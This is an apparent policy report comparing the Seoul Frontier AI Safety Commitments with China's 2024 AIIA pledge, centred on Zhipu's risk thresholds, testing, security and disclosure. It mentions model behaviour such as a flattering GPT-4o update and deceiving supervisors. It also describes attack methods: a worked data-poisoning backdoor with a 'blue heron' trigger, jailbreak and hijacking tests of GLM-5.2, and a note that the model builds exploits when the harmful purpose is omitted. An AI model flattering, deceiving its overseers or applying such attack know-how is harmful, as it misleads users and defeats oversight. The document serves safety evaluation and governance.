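Chinese researchers were writing about stop limits in December 2024, the same month as the AIIA pledge. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" to warn that a model is approaching a "red line" of extreme risk. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it stricter checks. The paper presented the yellow line as an addition to policies like Anthropic's. Its ideas underlie the safety work of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute.

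The laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2025. The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered seven areas of risk and found no model over a red line. Most models were past the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none was past it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the report under the same title in February 2026. The update added newer models and tests, according to the laboratory's project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*.

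The latest version of the framework itself is 2.0, from July 2026. As Tse and colleagues describe it, red lines are unacceptable outcomes, with separate specifications for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Yellow lines are early warnings. Developers sort each model into one of three zones:

- In the green zone, they deploy it with standard measures.
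- In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and authorisation.
- In the red zone, they turn to extraordinary measures such as restrictions on development and deployment.

This comes much closer to the Seoul procedure than the December text does, because it sets a limit, a warning before the limit is reached and a consequence if it is crossed.

The document by Concordia AI and Zhipu adapts version 2.0 to open weights. Many of the safeguards for the yellow zone, such as checking users' identities and filtering what they type, stop working once anyone can run the model themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower capability thresholds for open models. They also recommend that developers restrict or stage the release of a model in the yellow zone, and suspend or postpone the release of one that crosses a red line until they have evaluated it again. If developers discover after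 release that a model belongs in the red zone, they can only try to limit the damage.

They also want developers to weigh a model's dangers against society's ability to cope with them, for instance through good cybersecurity or checks on orders of synthetic DNA. The same model could then be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply to open-weight models, which people in both societies can download. It also replaces a single test with an overall judgement, so outsiders would find it harder to tell when a developer had exceeded its risk limit.

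In the invented laboratory test, where the red line is a rise of 20 points, a developer following this approach would not publish the weights even in the better case if retraining could bring back the 26-point rise. Zhipu's staff helped write this advice, but it is meant for developers in general, and the document contains no promise by Zhipu to follow it with its own models.

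## Testing models before release

A company can only apply a risk limit if it has measured the risk, so both pledges include a promise to test. The promised tests cover different faults, and a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### The two clauses

The Seoul commitments cover testing in two places. In the best-practices paragraph published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models for "severe and novel threats". Under commitment I, they should also consider, "as appropriate", evaluations by independent third parties, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". For Zhipu, those other bodies would be ones that the Chinese government approves, such as CAICT or a state-backed laboratory. The promise of external red-teaming is not qualified by "as appropriate".

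In Commitment II of the China AI Industry Alliance text, companies promise that "dedicated simulation and red-teaming experts" will test their models before each release or update. For large models, they also promise to prioritize safety and reliability in understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and in the fields of industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

The Chinese wording, which CnAISDA kept in the 2025 version, is plainer than the English. The experts are a "professional simulation-testing team" (专业性的仿真测试团队), and nothing corresponds to the adverb "rigorously". Commitment I places the risk assessment team inside the company (内部), but Commitment II has no such word for the testing team, so a company could use its own staff or hire a contractor. The headline lists better model performance (模型效果) alongside safety as an aim of the testing, so some ordinary quality control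 would probably count.

The Chinese promise is stricter about timing. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess a model before deploying it, but their text does not mention updates, which can introduce new faults. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Commitment II would require a company to red-team such an update before releasing it, however small the change. But a short test would be enough, because the clause sets no minimum effort.

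Neither clause sets a pass mark, so a company could test a model, find serious faults, release it anyway and still keep its promise to test. Seoul's thresholds partly fill this gap for severe risks. Under the Chinese text, a company could use its risk baseline as a pass mark, but it doesn't have to.

### One model, two testers

Before a company releases a language model that can carry out tasks on a computer, a tester following the Seoul clause would recruit specialists in areas such as biology and computer security. They would try to get the model to help make a weapon or break into a computer system. They would also look for dangers that earlier models did not pose, such as the model deceiving the people who supervise it.

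A tester following Commitment II would probably start with simulations of ordinary work. In a mock clinic, a patient mentions an allergy early in a long conversation, and the tester checks whether the model later recommends a drug that would trigger it. In a mock bank, the model assesses two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's home province. The tester might also ask the model for legal precedents and check whether they exist.

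| Fault | Tester following the Seoul clause | Tester following Commitment II |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a novice with a biological weapon | Looks for it | Finds it only if the company adds the topic to its red-teaming |
| Helps an attacker break into a network | Looks for it | Same |
| Recommends a drug despite a known allergy | Probably misses it | Looks for it |
| Invents a court ruling | Probably misses it | Looks for it |
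| Stops refusing dangerous requests after an update | Misses it if the company does not treat the update as a new deployment | Can find it, if the red-teaming includes such requests |
| Becomes dangerous once a user has retrained it | May find it, as foreseeable misuse | Probably misses it |

The red-teaming sentence in Commitment II does not limit what companies can test for, so a Chinese company can test whether its model helps people build weapons. The next sentence, however, emphasises other faults. Far more people will encounter those faults, and a hospital choosing a model would learn more from the Chinese test. But a company could comply fully with Commitment II and never find out that its model can help someone build a weapon.

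### The AIIA's benchmark

The AIIA and CAICT also run their own tests, using the AI Safety Benchmark they launched in April 2024. According to Concordia AI, the benchmark covers the ethics of science and technology, data security, and content security, which means keeping forbidden or harmful material out of a model's answers. Most of the benchmark deals with typical content problems, but some questions concern hazardous chemicals or test whether a model is hostile to humanity.

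CAICT has updated its benchmark more regularly than its Chinese rivals have. *Abandoned?*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025. One had not tested new models since January 2024, and another still showed its results from December 2023. CAICT was publishing results every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024, when the companies signed the pledge, it tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images, including one from DeepSeek, against various attacks. It did not attribute the scores to companies.

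The first results for 2025 covered only hallucination, when models make things up, and Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking. He withdrew that conclusion in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed detailed tests of models that write code. In July 2025 CAICT had graded 15 models from three signatories: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one a "controllable" risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

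Readers can learn little about any one company from these numbers. Zhipu's four models could be the four in the two safest grades, or they could include both high-risk ones. CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, which may make companies more willing to take part, but customers can't use those grades to choose a safer model.

CAICT also reported that the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 tripled under attack (a 200% increase). This result is hard to interpret too, because ChinAI doesn't give the starting rate, and a rise from 1% to 3% is a very different problem from a rise from 20% to 60%.

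Some tests do name the model. CAICT and Ant Group, which signed the pledge, examined DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A group at Peking University found that one short question could make R1 reason endlessly. Commitment II makes reliable reasoning a priority, but outsiders had to report this failure. The clause would be stronger if it required outside testers, as Seoul's does.

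In its July 2025 notice about the revised pledge, CAICT announced that it would work with the signatories to put the promises into practice through disclosure and "testing and verification" (测试验证). The notice gives no schedule and no consequences for a company that fails. CAICT also drafted the pledge and runs the secretariat of the alliance the companies belong to, so it has good access to them but also a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

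The 2026 round of evaluations may show how this works. CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. ChinAI lists five categories:

- the safety of models themselves, including those that write code
- the platforms on which companies develop models
- applications, such as AI on smartphones
- the use of AI for security work, including automated tests with agents
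- infrastructure, including a measure of how independently AI writes code

A certificate implies some standard, which Commitment II lacks. But registration is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the ministry also leads, has been recruiting companies to build another safety benchmark. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reports that the centre considers current frameworks inadequate for complex governance needs.

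### The test that companies have to pass

The strictest test most Chinese chatbots face is the one the law requires for registration. According to Concordia AI, the developer tests the model against a bank of questions based on a technical document from TC260. Regulators get access to the model before release to check its performance, and the provincial and national authorities must both approve it. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had been registered.

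Unlike Commitment II, this process includes an outside tester and the power to refuse. But it tests for different things, chiefly content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its section on what to evaluate covers only cyberattacks.

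Chinese law also does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models, according to Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, she said the system depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. Commitment II therefore goes beyond a company's legal duties, even though it sets no pass mark.

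### What Zhipu has reported

The best evidence on Zhipu's own testing comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute published with its index in July 2026. The institute asked companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release. Zhipu answered no. The other four respondents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, answered yes and each named at least one outside tester.

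It is not quite clear which model Zhipu meant. The survey lists GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's current model, but the index applies the answer to GLM-5, from February 2026. The survey's list is probably left over from an earlier edition, since it also names GPT-5 for OpenAI, whose answers are about GPT-5.5.

This answer is hard to reconcile with Zhipu's Seoul promise of external red-teaming. In its defence, Zhipu could point out that the question concerned only tests it had commissioned from independent bodies, which would exclude a regulator's check or a test by a partner with financial ties. It could also point out that the Seoul clause on red-teaming does not require outsiders to do their testing before release. Neither defence is strong, because tests are meant to find faults while the company can still fix them.

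Other Seoul signatories besides Zhipu also have gaps here. The index found no outside testing specified in xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 and no public mention of any by Mistral. It also found none for DeepSeek or Alibaba, though they had made only the Chinese version of the promise. None of the nine companies reported having independent experts review the quality of its dangerous-capability tests.

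Another question was about task-specific fine-tuning, in which a tester retrains a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, as a capable attacker might, and then measures how well it does. The answer that appears to be Zhipu's, judging by the order of the columns, is "partial", meaning that the company did this in one or two risk areas. The area listed is deceptive alignment and autonomy, which covers whether a model hides its aims or acts on its own.

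If the answer is Zhipu's, the company did more of this testing than OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did none, saying that it does not release that model's weights. A better comparison for Zhipu, which publishes its weights, is OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it retrained the model for biological and cyber tasks and published the results. Zhipu listed neither biology nor cyberattacks.

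Zhipu also told the institute that it had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Changes made after testing can undo what the testers checked. Zhipu described a "Safety Center" of at least ten technical staff who work on preventing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and on classifiers, which are programs that screen requests or answers. Zhipu appears to test its models, but it publishes very little about how it does so.

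The institute looked for details of dangerous-capability tests on GLM-5 and found none for biological and chemical risks, automated AI research, deception or manipulation. The closest it found was a score of 43.2% on a public test of finding weaknesses in real software, published in *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's technical report on the model. The institute did not count this as risk assessment because the report presents it as a measure of ability. The same score could be used in a risk assessment, but the assessment would also have to explain how high a score would be dangerous.

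Zhipu published no more about safety with its next model. When CAISI examined GLM-5.2, it noted that Zhipu had reported no results for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's report is dated 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Zhipu released GLM-5.2. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so it did not need Zhipu's permission or help. It used the compressed version that Zhipu seems to offer its customers, and checked its setup by reproducing two of Zhipu's published scores, in science and mathematics.

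| Test | Method | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with an openly harmful or unauthorised purpose, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks in which the model works step by step on turning a known software flaw into an attack | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, scored for compliance and detail | Answered fewer than other Chinese models but far more than American ones |
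| Hijacking by planted instructions | 31 public attacks, then attacks generated automatically | Probably more robust than rival open models |

GLM-5.2 usually refused when the request made a harmful purpose plain, but it did the same kind of work when the request gave no purpose. An attacker can simply leave the purpose out. But refusing every such task would hinder security researchers, who build exploits to show that a flaw needs fixing.

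How useful this help is depends on the model's skill. On the full set of exploit tasks, GLM-5.2 achieved about 21% of the possible goals, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. For that comparison, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. It rated GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

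The biology result needs more caution because CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident but wrong answer could count against the model as much as a useful one. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so getting past a refusal did not always get an attacker more information.

CAISI also belongs to a government that competes with China in AI and has an interest in showing that American models are safer. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on biology, malicious requests or hijacking, because CAISI keeps the questions private. But the exploit tasks come from a public benchmark developed by university researchers, so anyone with enough computing power can check the most damaging result. CAISI also reported findings that favour Zhipu, including that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against attack than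 the other Chinese models it tested.

Unequal safeguards are a bigger problem for the comparison. In the refusal tests, the American models had their usual outer safeguards, including classifiers where the developer used them, while GLM-5.2 had none. This fairly tests the model people download, but Zhipu's own online service may block more requests. Zhipu's Safety Center works on such classifiers, and CAISI warns that tests through Zhipu's service could give different results.

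CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because its testers used only prompts and left the model's refusals in place. They did not retrain the model for dangerous tasks to estimate the worst case. Zhipu seems to have done this kind of retraining for an earlier model, but only for deception and autonomy.

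## Protecting data, infrastructure and model weights

A model can pass every test and still do harm if someone tampers with its training data or breaks into the computers that run it. Commitments III and IV of the December 2024 text, a third of the Chinese pledge, address these dangers. The security promises in the Seoul text mainly concern theft of the model itself.

### Training data

In Commitment III of the China AI Industry Alliance text, companies promise data protection policies and technical measures to "detect and promptly address" data poisoning. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful examples in a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants.

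Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails, each marked as spam or harmless. An attacker slips in 100 scam emails that contain the phrase "blue heron" and are marked as harmless. The filter learns to associate the phrase with harmless emails. It still does well in the company's tests, because ordinary emails rarely mention blue herons, but it lets through the scams the attacker later sends with that phrase. A hidden trigger like this is called a backdoor.

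Spot checks are a weak defence. The attacker's emails make up only 1% of the total, so an employee who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the employee would have to read about 300, and would still have to notice that something was wrong. Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, so developers also need to check where the text comes from. CAICT recommends vetting each source, cleaning the data and supervising the people who label it.

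Bad data can also get in without an attacker. CAICT cites Tsinghua University research that put the pollution rate of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models at 46.6%. A model's vocabulary is the list of words and word fragments it uses to build text. Ant Group, a signatory, worked with the researchers on an automatic way to find the polluted entries.

Commitment III covers such accidents too, because companies also promise accurate and reliable training data. The English text describes them as "ensuring" this, which no developer of a large model could do. The promise is achievable in the Chinese version that CnAISDA printed, where the verb is 把控, which is closer to "keeping a check on".

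### Customers' data

The rest of Commitment III concerns "operational data" (业务数据), which includes what users type and upload. Companies promise to encrypt this data and control access to it in order to protect trade secrets, users' privacy and the databases that users upload. The Chinese term for these databases, 知识库 ("knowledge base"), means a collection of documents that a model can search before it answers.

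If a law firm uploads its case files to a chatbot service, encryption protects them against a thief who copies the disks but doesn't have the key. It doesn't stop an employee of the AI company who has the key, or another customer whose account has access to the wrong folder. Access controls are meant to stop both. Because the model has to read the files unencrypted, it could also quote one client's file to another. The commitment rules out such unauthorised outputs too. CAICT has proposed a question-answering system that checks each user's permissions and answers accordingly.

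In the Chinese text, the companies promise only encrypted storage (加密存储). CAICT advises companies to encrypt data in transit too, which protects it from eavesdropping.

A larger gap is that the clause restricts who may see a company's data but not how much the company collects. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Chinese cybersecurity agency found in 2025 that Zhipu's chatbot app, Qingyan, had collected more information than its users had authorised. Chinese rules on AI services already forbid collecting unnecessary personal information, so the law is stricter than the pledge on this point.

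The institute also reports that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba train their models on users' input by default, as several Western companies do. An attacker could therefore try to poison a future model through the chat window, and users' private details could end up in its weights, where encrypting the original files would not protect them.

### Infrastructure

Commitment IV covers the software and hardware that AI systems run on. Companies promise to protect both, monitor them for break-ins, and run regular penetration tests, in which friendly hackers look for weaknesses that attackers could use. If an attack succeeds, an incident response plan should set out emergency procedures, clear responsibilities and improvements to make afterwards. Without a plan, staff could lose the first hours working out who is allowed to shut down a server, and the same attack might work again.

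Penetration testers attack the computers around a model, while red-teamers mostly try to make the model itself misbehave. According to CAICT, iFlytek, a signatory, tests its training platform, the interface through which programs use its models, and its administrators' website. The testers look for functions that respond to people who lack permission to use them, and for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Tencent, another signatory, has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses.

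A case in CAICT's report shows why this work matters even if the model is faultless. When people ran DeepSeek's models with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers, the program left a network port open by default and did not check who was connecting. Strangers could extract sensitive information, feed in false information or disable the service. A basic penetration test would have found the open port, but Commitment IV did not oblige DeepSeek to run one, because Ollama is not DeepSeek's product and the computers belonged to other people.

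Companies promise to "identify and report" vulnerabilities, but neither language version of the commitment specifies who should receive the report on these tests, so an internal memo from the testers to their manager would probably be enough. Less information is available on incident response, though the Future of Life Institute credits Zhipu with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

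### Theft of the model

In the Seoul text, companies promise the UK and Republic of Korea governments that they will invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased model weights. Commitment III repeats this promise for unreleased weights. The text contains no specific promises on poisoned data, customers' files or emergency plans.

Weights are computer files, and a thief who copies them gets the result of months of expensive training without the filters and account checks of the developer's own service. The text mentions insiders because some employees already have access to the weights, while an outsider has to break in first. A thief could also deploy a model that the developer had withheld under the Seoul promise not to deploy models that are too dangerous.

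The December 2024 commitments do not mention model weights. Commitment IV would make it harder to steal weights from the servers of a public chatbot, but the monitoring it promises covers deployed systems, and an unreleased model may exist only on the machines that trained it. iFlytek's tests of its training platform therefore go beyond what Commitment IV promises. Weights are also trade secrets, and Commitment III protects trade secrets only in a sentence about operational data.

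| Incident | December 2024 Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants false examples in training data | Detect and deal with them (III) | No specific promise |
| A hacker copies customers' uploaded files | Encryption and access control (III) | No specific promise |
| An attack takes a chatbot offline | Monitoring and an emergency plan (IV) | No specific promise |
| An employee copies an unreleased model | No specific promise | Safeguards against insiders |
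| An outsider discovers a flaw | No promise to encourage a report | Incentives to look for flaws and report them |
| A stranger retrains a published model to remove its refusals | "Appropriate" safety measures on release (I) | General risk assessment, which includes foreseeable misuse |

The Chinese promises are easier to check than the Seoul ones. A customer can ask a signatory when it last ran a penetration test or who is in charge during an emergency. The main Seoul promise is to "invest" in safeguards, which a company could meet by spending even a small sum.

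The commitment to protect unreleased weights also applies only until a company publishes them. Zhipu has signed the Seoul text, but it publishes its leading models and so has to guard each one only until its release. Alibaba has not made this commitment, although it has more to lose from theft because it keeps its best model private.

### Reports from outsiders

The Seoul signatories also commit to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The usual method is a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who finds a flaw and reports it privately. Without a reward, an outsider who finds a flaw may sell it, publish it or not bother to report it. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

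The Future of Life Institute found no public bug bounty at Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Only Zhipu had promised, in the Seoul commitments, to encourage bug reports. The search focused on rewards for finding faults in a model's behaviour, so it may have missed a programme for ordinary software bugs. Zhipu could also meet the Seoul commitment with incentives other than money. The institute also found no programme at Mistral, which signed the commitments at the same time as Zhipu.

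China has a partial substitute in CAICT's database of AI vulnerabilities, which takes reports from security companies and independent hackers and assesses their value. Outsiders can report a flaw there even if the developer offers no reward. But CAICT complains in the same report that information about vulnerabilities is scattered among companies, with no common platform for sharing it, so the database has evidently not solved the problem yet.

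### Open releases

Commitment I contains a promise on open-source releases that has no counterpart in the Seoul text: 开源时采取相应的安全措施, roughly "when open-sourcing, take corresponding safety measures". The English version uses "appropriate" for 相应, which loses the suggestion that the measures should correspond to something. The most natural reading is that they should match the risk, so a model that can find weaknesses in software would need stronger measures than one that only translates text. The text does not specify who decides which measures a model needs.

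The clause matters most for companies that publish their models, such as Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Retraining can undo a published model's refusals, and a safer version released later does not replace the copies people already have. CAICT acknowledges that simple developer-side protections are hard to apply to open-source models. If a model stays within a risk limit only because of its safeguards, anyone who removes them by retraining can push it past that limit.

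Open weights also have a security advantage. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so no patient records reach the developer. CAICT recommends local deployment for sensitive fields such as medicine and finance, and reports that most Chinese banks choose it for outside AI technology. But the hospital must then secure the computers itself, as the Ollama case shows.

### What "appropriate" could mean

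On the loosest reading, a licence that forbids harmful use would be enough. It would deter a hospital or a bank but would be unlikely to stop a criminal. Measures that work even when users ignore the licence would be more useful, and the company has to take most of them before release. It could retrain the model for dangerous tasks itself to test how harmful the model could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, because adding missing knowledge through retraining should be harder than removing a refusal.

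Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes release as a gradient between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A developer could offer a model through its own service for a few months and watch how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. It could also publish only a smaller model.

Other measures would help honest users, though they would not stop someone who wants a model without safeguards. CAICT points out that companies building on someone else's model often know little about its data and can only add protections afterwards. A developer could publish more about the training data, provide a filter to run alongside the model, and explain how to install the model securely, which would prevent mistakes like Ollama's open port.

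The closest thing to official guidance is the Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models, which CAICT issued with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and others in July 2025. City News Service's *Open Source Safety Initiatives Unveiled as AI Agents Enter Everyday Business* (2025) lists the initiative's four principles: safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, responsible use and inclusive international collaboration. CAICT drafted the pledge, so its views on the clause matter, but these principles are too general to determine whether a particular model is safe to publish.

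Recent releases show little sign of stronger measures. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu released GLM-5, and DeepSeek its V4 model, without tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive retraining. Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral's Large 3 also lacked them, so the problem is not limited to Chinese companies.

Alibaba has taken the most cautious approach of the three, keeping the weights of Qwen 3.5 Max private while publishing less capable Qwen models. Its motive may well be commercial, since it is easier to charge for a model that nobody can download. Keeping the weights private still limits which models outsiders can retrain, though the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the published Qwen models either.

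## What must be disclosed, and to whom

Customers and researchers can't see how a company sets its risk limits, tests its models or guards its servers, so they depend on what it tells them. Companies that signed the Seoul Commitments promise to report on how they handle severe risks, while those that signed the December 2024 commitments promise mainly to describe their models and warn people about the dangers.

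### What the Seoul signatories must report

In commitment VII of the text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies promise "public transparency on the implementation" of commitments I to VI. A company should therefore explain how it assesses its models, what its risk thresholds are, how it keeps risks below them and who is responsible. The UK government press release described this as transparency about companies' "approaches", which is slightly weaker because a company can describe an approach it has not implemented.

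A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear from the wording whether the proportionality test applies to both grounds. If it applies only to commercial information, a company may withhold anything whose publication would add even a little risk, however much the public would benefit from knowing it.

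Either way, the company itself weighs whether to disclose. It can easily justify withholding the questions in a test on biological weapons, since they could guide an attacker. It should clearly disclose the name of the person in charge of safety, because neither exception plausibly covers it. A bad test result is harder to judge. The company could call it commercially sensitive because it would worry investors, but the public has a strong interest in knowing about it.

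Companies "should still share" the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home government or a body it appoints, "as appropriate". Outsiders might never learn whether Zhipu, for example, had given a Chinese ministry a full account or none at all.

Under Commitment VIII, companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess a model's risks, judge whether the safety framework is adequate and check that the company follows it. The
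words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no outsiders do. Customers would still learn from that answer that they have only the company's word. Zhipu gave part of such an answer when it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

Commitment VII does not cover the best-practices paragraph. In that paragraph, companies separately promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". But they do not have to tell anyone whether they have kept the paragraph's other promises, such as protecting weights from theft or rewarding people who report flaws.

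### What the Chinese signatories must disclose

Under Commitment V of the China AI Industry Alliance text, companies promise to disclose their safety governance measures, provide clear information about a model's capabilities, "applicable fields" and limitations, and inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others".

In the Chinese wording, which CAICT published with the 2025 version, the governance measures are 实践举措, roughly "practical measures". A company should therefore describe what it does, not just state its principles. But it can choose which measures to describe and in how much detail, which probably explains why the commitment needs no exception for commercial secrets.

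The Chinese commitments also require less information about uses than the Seoul commitments do. A signatory has to name the fields a model is suited to, but not the ones it is unsuited to. It could recommend a model for translation and office work without warning hospitals against using it for diagnosis, unless it treats that unsuitability as a limitation of the model.

The choice of document matters for open models. Users of Zhipu's own chatbot accept its service agreement, but someone who uses GLM-5.2 through another company's website may never see that agreement, so any warning should also be in the documentation that comes with the weights. Commitment V allows the warning to be in either document and does not require both.

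| | Seoul Commitments | December 2024 Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of risks | How the company carries out commitments I to VI | Governance measures, chosen by the company |
| The model | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses | Capabilities, suitable fields, limitations |
| Dangers | Examples of intolerable situations (II) | Potential risks |
| Role of outsiders | An explanation, even if they have none (VIII) | No promise |
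| Audience | The public; trusted actors for sensitive details | The public and "all stakeholders" |
| Timing | Safety framework before the Paris summit; updates when the approach changes | No date |
| Exceptions | Added risk; disproportionate loss of commercial secrets | None stated |

Neither text requires companies to disclose information about a model by its release date, so a company could release a model today and explain its limitations six months later.

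### Two specimen disclosures

Suppose a company puts this invented passage in its service agreement:

> The model can write, translate, summarise documents and generate code. It is suitable for office work and study. Its answers may be inaccurate, out of date or biased, and users should check them. Our safety team tests every version before release.

These four sentences arguably meet Commitment V, since they cover the model's capabilities, its fields of use, its limitations and risks, and one governance measure. They would be of little help to a customer choosing between two models, because "may be inaccurate" describes both a model that errs once in a thousand answers and one that errs once in five. CAICT reported in January 2026 that, in its own tests, current language models made things up in more than 10% of their output, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than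 30%. A company with similar figures for its own model could withhold them and still honour Commitment V.

The same passage falls well short of Seoul's commitment VII, since it gives no threshold, no severe risk and no procedure for a model that proves too dangerous. The company would have to add something like this:

> We tested whether the model helps untrained people with a hazardous laboratory task. We do not accept a rise of 20 percentage points or more in their success rate, because beyond that level we expect serious accidents. After we trained the model to refuse such requests, the rise was below our limit. If it had reached the limit, our head of safety would have stopped the release. We are withholding the test questions because they could help an attacker. A university laboratory reviewed our test. Nobody outside the company has judged our limit or checked that we keep to it.

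The last two sentences are for commitment VIII. A full disclosure would cover other severe risks in the same way, but even this paragraph is specific enough for another laboratory to argue that 20 points is too high or run a similar test of its own.

### Test results and incidents

The second specimen passage states that the model stayed below the limit but does not give the score. Neither pledge requires companies to publish test results. A Seoul signatory could hardly explain how it assesses risk without mentioning its tests, but it could leave out the scores, and readers would not know whether the model passed easily or narrowly. In Commitment VI of the Chinese text, however, companies promise to share research findings with the public, which could include test results if a company treats its testing as research.

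The pledges don't require incident reports either. If a criminal used a signatory's model to break into a bank, the company could fix the weakness without telling anyone. The closest promise in the Seoul commitments is "to work toward information sharing", with no details about what information or who would receive it.

Some American signatories have gone further. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on how people have misused their models. OpenAI does this even though, as it told the institute, no written policy requires it to notify any outside body. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed, through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not disclose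 which companies had shared what.

California now requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. CAICT complains that industry generally has no agreed procedure for reporting, assessing and fixing risks. A common form for incident reports would have been a useful addition to the Chinese pledge.

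### Labels on AI-generated content

Only the Seoul signatories promise to help users recognise AI-generated content. They commit to "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". The commitment covers a cloned voice or a fake photograph but not an essay. It does not require a visible label, so a hidden mark would probably satisfy it if users had a tool to read the mark.

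The AIIA may have seen no need for such a promise because China already regulated deepfakes when the alliance wrote its pledge. The omission matters less now that Chinese rules, in force since September 2025, require both explicit labels that people can notice and implicit labels embedded in the file.

CAICT describes two kinds of mark, one visible and one hidden. The visible mark is the words "AI-generated", shown in a service's chat window or on a picture or video. The hidden mark can identify the model version and the user, so that investigators can trace abuse. The Seoul commitment concerns only viewers, who just want to know whether a video is real, while the hidden mark may also let the authorities find out who made it.

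CAICT reports that much AI-generated material on short-video platforms still has no label, partly because hidden marks are hard to detect accurately and checking for them takes a lot of computing power. Some accounts mass-produce posts or use fake product pictures to attract customers. TikTok, Meta and OpenAI use a common standard, C2PA, to record where a file came from, but the record is easily lost when someone compresses or edits the file. Some platforms may also choose not to read each other's records.

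A company that signed only the December pledge is therefore legally required to label AI-generated content, though the pledge doesn't include labeling. The Seoul promise adds little for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI within China, but it could matter more for their services in countries without such a law.

### What companies file with regulators

Chinese law also requires companies to give the authorities information that the public may never see. CAICT describes a chain of algorithm filing, security assessments and enforcement campaigns, and advises companies to complete the assessment and filing before they launch a generative AI service. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing.

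Filing overlaps only partly with Zhipu's Seoul promise to give its home government details that are too sensitive to publish. The tests required for filing focus on forbidden content and discrimination. To keep the Seoul promise, Zhipu would also have to tell the authorities about its thresholds for severe risks and how close its models come to them.

Filing does not fulfil Commitment V either, because that promise is about informing the public. Users can learn from a chatbot's registration that it passed an official check, but not what the model does badly.

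### The disclosures of July 2025

In July 2025, 18 Chinese companies published descriptions of 43 practices on a website for the pledge, according to CAICT's January 2026 report. The entries covered all six commitments and included the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

The baselines are the most interesting item on that list because Commitment I lets a company keep its baseline secret, yet at least one company evidently chose to say something about its own. The report doesn't give the baseline or name the company, so readers can't tell whether the baseline is a measurable limit or a general aim.

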